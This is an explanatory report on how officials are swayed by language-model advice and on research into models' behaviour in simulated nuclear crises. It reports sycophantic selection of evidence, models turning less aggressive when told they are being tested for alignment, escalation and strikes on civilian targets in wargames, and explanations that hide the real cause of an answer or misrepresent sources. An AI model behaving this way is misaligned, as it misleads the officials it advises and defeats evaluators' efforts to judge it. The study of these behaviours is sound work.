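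Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive. Participants had little chance of spotting a bad adviser unaided because the questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent right when choosing between two options.

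### The cost of finding out

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises reviews of clinical AI, which report that people defer more as a machine's output becomes harder to verify. Even a small extra burden on the person checking can matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with the source table on the same screen. Half had only to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

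People who had to supply the right figure let more of the AI's errors through, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others). The extra work made people less inclined to object, whether or not the AI was wrong. The checking rule leaves out wrongly rejected answers, since it is based on the assumption that a check never leads anyone to reject a correct one.

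The kind of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. If those rates are used as *d* in the analyst's sum, at a reliability of 98 per cent, a check prevents about 20 minutes of loss from copying errors but only about 7 minutes from conceptual errors. A 10-minute check is therefore worth making for copying errors but not for conceptual ones. This is a problem for staff work, where the worst mistake in a summary is more likely to be a misread intention than a mistyped grid reference.

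Longer documents take even more work to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reader must check in an AI-written document. Suppose that half of all documents are clean, that the rest contain two false claims each, and that the reader recognises every false claim on checking it. To be 80 per cent sure that a document is clean, the reader must check 5 claims in a document of 10, or 40 in a document of 80, and find nothing wrong. To be 90 per cent sure, the reader must check 7 of the 10, or 53 of the 80. An official who reads the first page of a long briefing carefully and finds no errors therefore has little evidence that the rest is accurate.

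### Fluent prose

A well-written answer can sound as though it comes from someone who knows the subject. A person who has never studied a treaty will usually struggle to write three clear paragraphs about it, so fluency is some evidence of a person's knowledge. A language model can write equally fluent paragraphs whether or not they are accurate.

The chatbot experiments give some support to this idea. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model persuaded people much more than a bare statement that the model had chosen option A. Language models also persuaded participants 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers. Arguments for the truth were only slightly more persuasive than arguments for a falsehood, and only when participants had been very confident of their first answer. Reading a model's reasons, then, did little to help people tell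 good advice from bad.

Fluency may not be the cause, though, because a conversation also contains reasons, replies to objections and compliments. Flattery was the tactic most strongly correlated with success. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, calls the effect of fluent and assured language a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same wrong content in polished and in clumsy prose.

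### A model that agrees

Agreement from a second source normally makes a belief more credible. But a language model may tailor its answer to what the user has just said, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Its agreement is then not independent evidence, though the user may still treat it as if it were. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they receive.

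In an invented case, two analysts are watching an army near a border. One suspects an attack and the other suspects an exercise. Fuel convoys would appear in 80 per cent of reports before an attack and 40 per cent during an exercise. Each analyst starts with even odds and asks a model for ten reports, and the model picks reports typical of what that analyst suspects.

The first analyst sees eight reports with convoys and two without. Each report with a convoy doubles the odds of an attack (0.8 ÷ 0.4), and each report without one cuts them to a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6). The odds become 2⁸ ÷ 3², or about 28 to 1, so the analyst is 97 per cent sure of an attack. The second analyst sees four reports with convoys and six without. The odds become 2⁴ ÷ 3⁶, or about 1 to 46, so this analyst puts the chance of an attack at 2 per cent. Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly but assumed that the reports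 were a fair sample. Their average belief is still about 50 per cent, where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that such a model makes each user more certain without moving belief, averaged over many users, any closer to the truth.

The study tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle from the 1960s. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 then supplied another example. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". An example like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so people who see it cannot tell that their guess is wrong.

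| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Followed its default behaviour | 5.9% |

The unmodified chatbot did no better than one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence about as much. Random examples led to five times as many discoveries. More people dropped out of the group that saw random examples, but the gap is too large for dropout to explain. The chatbot told to praise people did not produce the worst results, which suggests that the choice of examples caused the harm, not the compliments. An analyst could therefore turn off a model's flattery and still receive a one-sided selection of evidence.

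The puzzle suits the theory because its true rule is broader than most people's first guess. If their guesses had been too broad, testing examples that fit those guesses could have exposed the error. The participants also spent only about five minutes on a task with nothing at stake.

### Who bears the loss

The checking rule assumes that the person who pays for the check also suffers from the error. In a large organisation that is often untrue. If the analyst bears only a share *s* of the loss, the check is worth making from the analyst's own point of view when

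(1 − *r*) × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*

If the analyst bears a tenth of the loss and the model is right 98 per cent of the time, checking saves the analyst 1.2 minutes on average but takes 10. The organisation wants the check, but the analyst has good reason to skip it and would start checking only if the model were wrong more than one time in six. This isn't automation bias, since the analyst may know exactly how often the model fails. A deadline has a similar effect because it makes those ten minutes matter more to the person who has to meet it.

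Incentives can also lead officers to check and reject a machine's advice too often. They will do so if their unit punishes them for following bad advice but never for ignoring good advice.

People may feel less responsible for a loss when they share the decision with a machine. An officer whose decision turns out to be wrong can blame the model if they followed it, but not if they overrode it. The evidence for this is thin. The registration of a trial of doctors using ChatGPT (Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*) lists diffusion of responsibility among the suspected causes of automation bias, but the trial compared good advice with bad and could not isolate that cause. Leib and colleagues had earlier found that whether advice came from an AI or a person affected how responsible people seemed for selfish behaviour, but not how willing others were to pay to punish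 them.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on actual use of a language model. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven problems of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

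Participants with access to a chatbot, GPT-4o, could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a laboratory, a third of them without the chatbot. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

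| Share of answers correct | Without AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, right advice from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall (77 out of 100, against 65 without it), although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

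People accepted the model's wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 73.2 per cent of the time across all three, which included participants who had rewards and feedback. Both figures are in circulation, rounded to 80 and 73 per cent. Across all three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the problem 20 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7 per cent of the time.

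Both figures count only the problems on which people opened the chat, which they did about half the time. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of the problems with wrong advice and followed the advice on 79.8 per cent of those, or about 42 per cent of all problems with wrong advice. Some would have made the same mistake anyway, since people without AI got more than half of their answers wrong. The 14-point loss of accuracy is therefore the better measure of the wrong advice's effect.

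Time pressure seems to have made people less likely to find the right answer after doubting a wrong one, but not much less likely to doubt it. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People did not accept more wrong answers under the limit (72.3 per cent) than without it (74.6 per cent). In the pooled analysis, however, people in a hurry were less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one. They did so in 6 per cent of cases.

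When people were given both rewards and feedback, they rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers, up from 20 per cent, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. Their reliance was better calibrated, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the gap in their accuracy between right and wrong advice hardly narrowed (from 38 points to 36).

Shaw and Nave did not test rewards and feedback separately, but other experiments suggest that feedback had the larger effect. In the study by Jones and colleagues, feedback alone cut the influence of an always-wrong chatbot by more than half. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants and found no improvement. The checking rule may explain why. Someone who thinks a chatbot is 98 per cent reliable and has an even chance of catching its errors gains an average of a fifth of a cent by checking a 20-cent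 answer. That gain rises to 5 cents if feedback has taught them that the chatbot is wrong half the time.

Accepting the wrong answers was not always foolish, because participants did not know that anyone had tampered with the chatbot, and in most groups mistakes carried no penalty. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that what he and Nave call "cognitive surrender" does not make using AI irrational. The experiments do not show that people recognised the errors they accepted, so Defense One went too far in reporting that users rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong. Participants who trusted AI more followed more bad advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed hard thinking resisted it better.

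### Doctors given wrong advice

The closest evidence on trained professionals comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

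Doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but the planted errors appeared in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about twice as large, or 28 points.

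Training and professional knowledge did not fully protect these doctors. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that it can be, because wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below what they managed unaided.

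Experience helps people somewhat in resisting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results of a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20 per cent of the images correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for each group when it was right. The advice was a simple category rather than a language model's argument, so fluent prose cannot explain the effect.

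Doctors also sometimes rely on a model too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American doctors access to a language model for a similar set of cases. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. Some of the doctors who used the model may have asked it poor questions, but as a group they missed most of the benefit it could have given them, so teaching them to be more sceptical would have been the wrong remedy.

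### Trusted advice that changed nothing

People can also think highly of a model's advice without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before answering, some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some decided alone.

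Participants rated the model as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. This result and the cadets' moral choices both suggest that trust ratings are a poor measure of influence.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people resist bad advice, because a donation has no correct amount and the model gave participants little to resist. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, however, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for human advisers, and never challenged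 a plan outright. An adviser that mostly agrees will seldom change people's decisions, but it may make them more confident in decisions they had already made.

### What carries over to officials

None of these experiments involved officials using a language model at work, and their percentages are not forecasts. Most of the experiments, like the aircraft and drone tasks, gave advice that was wrong at least half the time, far more often than a current model would be wrong on routine questions.

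The finding about feedback probably applies best to military and diplomatic decisions, because it appeared in two separate sets of experiments with language models and fits the older research. It is also the most worrying finding for diplomacy and strategic intelligence. A targeting cell may get a damage assessment within days, but a foreign ministry that follows a model's forecast of how a rival will react rarely learns what would have happened otherwise, so its staff are more like the participants who never saw the right answers. Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI tools affect their users' judgment, and a former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy them was the reason.

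Officials may be less prone to this problem than the participants because they know their subjects, colleagues review much of their work, and a serious error can end a career. The doctors' results suggest that knowledge will help but won't be enough. Review helps only if the reviewer looks at the sources, because a second officer who reads only the same fluent summary adds very little to *d*.

The hardest cases are those in which an official cannot check the answer at all, perhaps because the sources are too highly classified. With *d* near zero, checking is never worth the effort, but that does not make the answer safe to act on. The official can still look for another source or report that the question is open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to do the latter, even when the advice was wrong and they were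 paid for accuracy. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right.

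## What assumptions lie behind a model's recommendation?

A language model's recommendation depends on assumptions that the official reading it usually cannot see. These may include that a rival is likely to back down or that a week's delay would be a defeat. Small changes to the question can also change the answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the facts of a crisis the same but added one sentence to a question about starting a war, and the average willingness of 20 models to start it fell by about two-thirds.

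### What is out of sight

Suppose a model advises a foreign minister to send two warships to a disputed reef instead of waiting for talks. The minister can read the advice and the reasons that come with it, but cannot see much of what shaped them:

- Developers choose the text from which a model learns and seldom publish a full list. If histories of deterrence outnumber accounts of quiet compromise, the model may treat a show of force as the normal response.
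- The developer, and sometimes the ministry, puts standing instructions (a "system prompt") in front of every question. A line telling the model to be decisive might discourage it from recommending delay.
- Advice to send ships implies a forecast of how the rival will react, even if the text never mentions one.
- The model has to weigh the risks of force against the cost of delay, and nobody may have told it how.
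- An aide who types "How should we respond?" has already implied that doing nothing is not an answer.

Human advisers have leanings too, but a minister may know that a particular admiral always wants to send ships, and can discount the admiral's advice accordingly. Officials haven't had time to learn a new model's leanings in the same way.

### What moves a model towards war

Researchers can estimate how much each fact affects a model's answers by varying the facts and recording how the answers change, a method called a conjoint experiment. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used this method on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed country and rated its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. The experiment used five scenarios resembling wars of this century and varied seven facts in each, with two possible values per fact. This gave 2⁷ = 128 versions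 of each scenario, and the model answered every version 100 times.

| Fact | Change | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | From 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | From 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | From limited to universal | −8.9 |
| Invader's military deaths | From 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic shock | From 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
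| Civilian deaths | From 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | From stable to closing soon | +1.1 |

The average score was 34.9. Together, the four costs lowered the score by 28.8 points, only slightly more than strong domestic support raised it. Chupilkin writes that each cost had around half the effect of support or victory, but the effects in the table are between a fifth and two-fifths as large. Civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four, but the comparison is uneven because the high figure for military deaths was at least ten times the low one, while the high figure for civilian deaths was at least double the low one.

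Another doubt is that the question, as printed, asks about invading Country B in every scenario, including the one in which B is a partner asking for protection. That scenario had the highest average score, 43.4, but it is hard to know which question the model was answering.

Four other models mostly gave priority to the same two facts, but their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An official using GPT-4o would hardly ever have seen it favour an invasion, and could not have told from its answers that GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer, favoured invasion much more.

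### One added sentence

Chupilkin's later experiment used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and five facts, each given only as "high" or "low". In half of the trials, the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness to start the war was 20.7 out of 100 without that sentence and 7.3 with it. Willingness fell for all 20 models. The smallest drop was 5.4 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the largest was 26.8 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell almost to zero.

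The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. Most of this change came from the arguments for war having less effect, rather than from greater concern for civilians. Relative to the spread of each model's scores, the effect of likely success fell by about a third and that of domestic support by half, while the effect of civilian deaths hardly changed.

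This could mislead a ministry choosing a model. If its questions are obviously a test, the ministry may approve behaviour that its staff will never see in daily use. However, the added sentence was unusually blunt, and the experiment did not include subtler ones.

The language of the question can change a model's recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country in a game where launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

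Telling Claude Sonnet to do all its analysis in English also raised its launch rate in the winning scenario from 40 to 93 per cent, although the prompt was already in English. Each rate comes from 30 runs of an artificial game whose prompt never mentioned civilians, so the rates can't be used to predict how often a model would recommend a strike to a real government. The differences between the rates are better evidence of what changes a recommendation, because the situation stayed the same.

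### Nuclear crises played by models

Two studies from 2024 began this line of research. In one, as Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight nations through a 14-day crisis. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most.

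In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same US–China crisis scenario as 107 national security experts. The models and the experts made similar choices on about half of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose more violent actions than GPT-4. Telling the models to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so a user who asked for a cautious adviser's view might not have got one. Newer models have long since replaced both.

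Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

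| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents worsened moves that were already severe.

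GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. Because deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. Even the losing sides did no more than reduce the violence. An official taking advice from such a model might never notice that concessions were missing from its advice.

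A plausible analysis can also be wrong about a rival, as one of the games shows. On turn 11 of 12, Claude was well ahead of GPT-5.2, which had recently made a nuclear threat without acting on it. Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude's forecast fitted GPT-5.2's past behaviour but not how it acted when it was about to lose. A briefing might reduce such a forecast to a brief remark that the rival is "unlikely to escalate".

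### The same question, different advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varying which country had the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Z.ai's GLM). Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

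The models' average rate of nuclear threats was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But an analyst who uses a model to play North Korea in an exercise should know that the country's name alone makes nuclear threats more likely.

Two officials could also get different advice by asking the same model the same question. All five runs of a crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, some runs chose a nuclear option and others did not. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a particular question, an official who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing that recommendation. An official who asks five separate times has about a 33 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.8⁵).

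Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but not whether its usual answer is sensible. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often. Restraint on one subject did not carry over to others. Claude never chose to use nuclear weapons, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

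The choice of model matters in targeting too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models against the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilian targets. Each model completed 30 simulations of an air war, playing six nations over 14 turns in each.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
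| Average civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. Five of the strikes were on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. If each nation took three actions a turn, a simulation would contain 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, and random choices would include about 42 strikes on civilian targets. Even Llama made far fewer, so the models tended to avoid these targets, but they did not follow the law in treating the ban on such strikes as absolute.

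The average expected death toll from strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also rose as the simulations went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A ministry that tested a model only on single questions could miss this increase.

### What simple instructions changed

Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B, to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They changed either the prompt or the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's output is. They scored actions from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60 for a nuclear attack.

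| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Added a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Told the model to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lowered the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lowered the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

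Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per setting of one small model are weak support for that conclusion, especially as some escalation remained with every technique. A lower escalation score also doesn't always mean better advice. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and a country that answered an invasion only with peace talks would score very well. If a ministry adds an instruction to reduce escalation without telling its staff, it also adds an assumption that they cannot see.

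Instructions can have unexpected effects. Lamparth and colleagues compared the models' choices with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities.

Asking a model for advice can make it leave out a warning it would otherwise give. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models business data that showed a correlation but did not prove causation. The models properly flagged this problem in 92 to 100 per cent of answers when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when it asked for practical advice on the same data.

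One follow-up request, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", brought the warning back in at least 71 per cent of cases for every model. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, but an official who asks how to build on the success of sanctions could have the same problem if nobody knows whether the sanctions worked.

### Where the escalation comes from

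Nobody yet knows why models escalate in wargames. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and avoided war. In the third, one side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

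League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, therefore suspect that the cause is the goals a game sets. They contrast this with Payne's view that the cause lies in the models, and with Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's argument that the training text contains far more about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson's few runs cannot settle the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so either this difference or the difference in goals could explain the results.

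They also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. In Payne's results, that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts. The rates for each model imply that at least one side went as far as tactical use in no fewer than 16 of the 21 games, or 76 per cent.

The other experiments suggest that no single explanation for escalation will be enough. Jensen and colleagues found that models differed on identical prompts, so the game cannot be the only cause. Chupilkin and Touchent found that the same model's answer changed with the prompt, so escalation is not a fixed trait of a model either. How much escalation comes from the prompt and how much from the model matters to a ministry, because rewriting a prompt is much cheaper than replacing a model.

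These studies mostly test models alone, so they show what a model's advice could contain but not whether officials would follow it. Only exercises with human decision-makers can test that. Many of the studies also had the model play a national leader, and a model might answer differently as an adviser.

### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

The minister could ask the model why it recommended the warships. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the important causes of an answer and correctly describes how they fit together. An explanation made of sound arguments can fail this test, just as a person can give good reasons for a decision they made on other grounds.

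To measure faithfulness, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for the lowest model to 89.9 per cent for the highest. For hints that pushed the models towards agreeing with the user, the overall rate was 53.9 per cent.

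By a rough keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint also appeared far more often in the models' reasoning before the answer (about 87.5 per cent of cases) than in the answer itself (28.6 per cent). Most officials will read only the answer. The exact rates are uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

A model may give a false reason when asked to explain its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a model that left Albert Einstein out of an answer about the twentieth century because researchers had planted a reason to do so in its reasoning. When asked why, the model said that Einstein had done most of his work before the twentieth century.

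Developers' safety training can distort summaries in a similar way. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled source documents that conflicted with that training. A Claude model argued in 65 per cent of its reasoning about these documents that the source was misinformation, and then misrepresented it. GPT-4o more often changed the content without mentioning the change. An analyst who needs an exact account of enemy propaganda could therefore receive a corrected version.

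Explanations are still useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations generally helped other models predict what they would do. The explanations misled every predictor in only about 7 per cent of cases for leading models and 15 per cent for small ones. But an official may not be able to tell a misleading explanation from any other, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews evidence that people often find explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

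Changing the question and running the model again is a better test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would this change your answer?* to trace the causes of odd model behaviour. One model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, and renaming two labels in the code cut that to 1 in 30. In another case, a standing instruction to reply with "NO other text" led a model to invent a file name, whereas without the instruction it reported that the file was missing. A full investigation cost one or two dollars, so a ministry could afford to run one.

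### One crisis in two wordings

In a hypothetical crisis, a neighbouring country's patrol boats are blocking supplies to an outpost on a disputed reef. The outpost has food for 12 days, nobody has fired, and analysts disagree about whether the neighbour's government ordered the blockade. Two aides give the same model these facts.

The first aide adds: "We must restore access by Friday. Rank these options: escort the supply ship with warships, disable the patrol boats, or drop supplies under fighter cover."

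The second adds: "What could we do, including waiting or talking, and what should we find out first?"

The first aide will probably get a plan for using the armed forces, because every option involves them. The second may well get advice to call the neighbour's government and find out who sent the boats. Both aides gave the model the same facts, but the first also gave it several assumptions.

| Assumption in the first wording | Evidence that it could matter |
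|---|---|
| Friday is a real deadline | GPT-5.2 escalated much further in Payne's games with deadlines |
| The aim is to restore access | League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons only after one side received a fixed objective |
| There are only three options | When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above", models chose it in 19% of crisis answers |
| The case is clear enough to act on | Okumura's models seldom questioned weak evidence when the prompt asked for practical advice |

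An official who sees only the resulting plan would have to ask:

1. What exactly did the aide type, and what standing instructions came before it?
2. Who set the Friday deadline, and what would we lose by waiting until the tenth day?
3. What does the plan assume the neighbour will do next, and what evidence supports that?
4. Which fact would have to change for the model to recommend waiting?
5. Does the advice stay the same without the deadline, with the countries' names swapped or in another language?
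6. Do five new runs agree, and does another company's model?

The aide can answer the first question, and the official's own staff can answer the second. The third needs an analyst who knows the neighbour. For the rest, the aide should rerun the prompt, changing one thing at a time. If removing the word "Friday" changes the recommendation from a naval escort to a phone call, the official knows that the advice depended on the deadline and can find out whether the deadline is real. None of this will reveal the training data, but a model from another developer may at least give a different answer.

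## How does a ranked list narrow the options people consider?

A ranked list can lead people to misjudge the options it shows or overlook the ones it leaves out. In an experiment with airline pilots, four in ten chose a poor route when a computer suggested it at the start, compared with one in ten of those who planned without suggestions. But a good list can also widen the choice by including an option the staff would have missed.

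In the reef crisis, the first aide narrowed the option set (the choices that reach the decision-maker) by typing three military options into the prompt. A model can also narrow the set, even when the aide asks an open question.

### The "triage trap"

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that missing options are a different problem from automation bias. He imagines a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. In ordinary automation bias, he writes, the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system favoured it. In the triage trap, the system has already discarded the other targets, so the commander can only approve the one that remains.

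Talbert argues that the two problems need different remedies, because teaching commanders to doubt a recommendation will not show them the alternatives. He wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

The argument relies on a narrow definition of automation bias. Talbert limits it to giving visible options the wrong weight, which roughly describes commission errors. The standard definition also covers omission errors, such as overlooking a second building because the software did not highlight it.

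But part of Talbert's argument still holds, because the pilot whose warning light did not come on could have checked the gauges, while the commander may have had nothing else to check.

| Where the better target was | Could the commander have found it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen, ranked lower | Yes | The commander misjudged a visible option |
| Off the screen, in footage the commander had time to open | Yes | Omission error |
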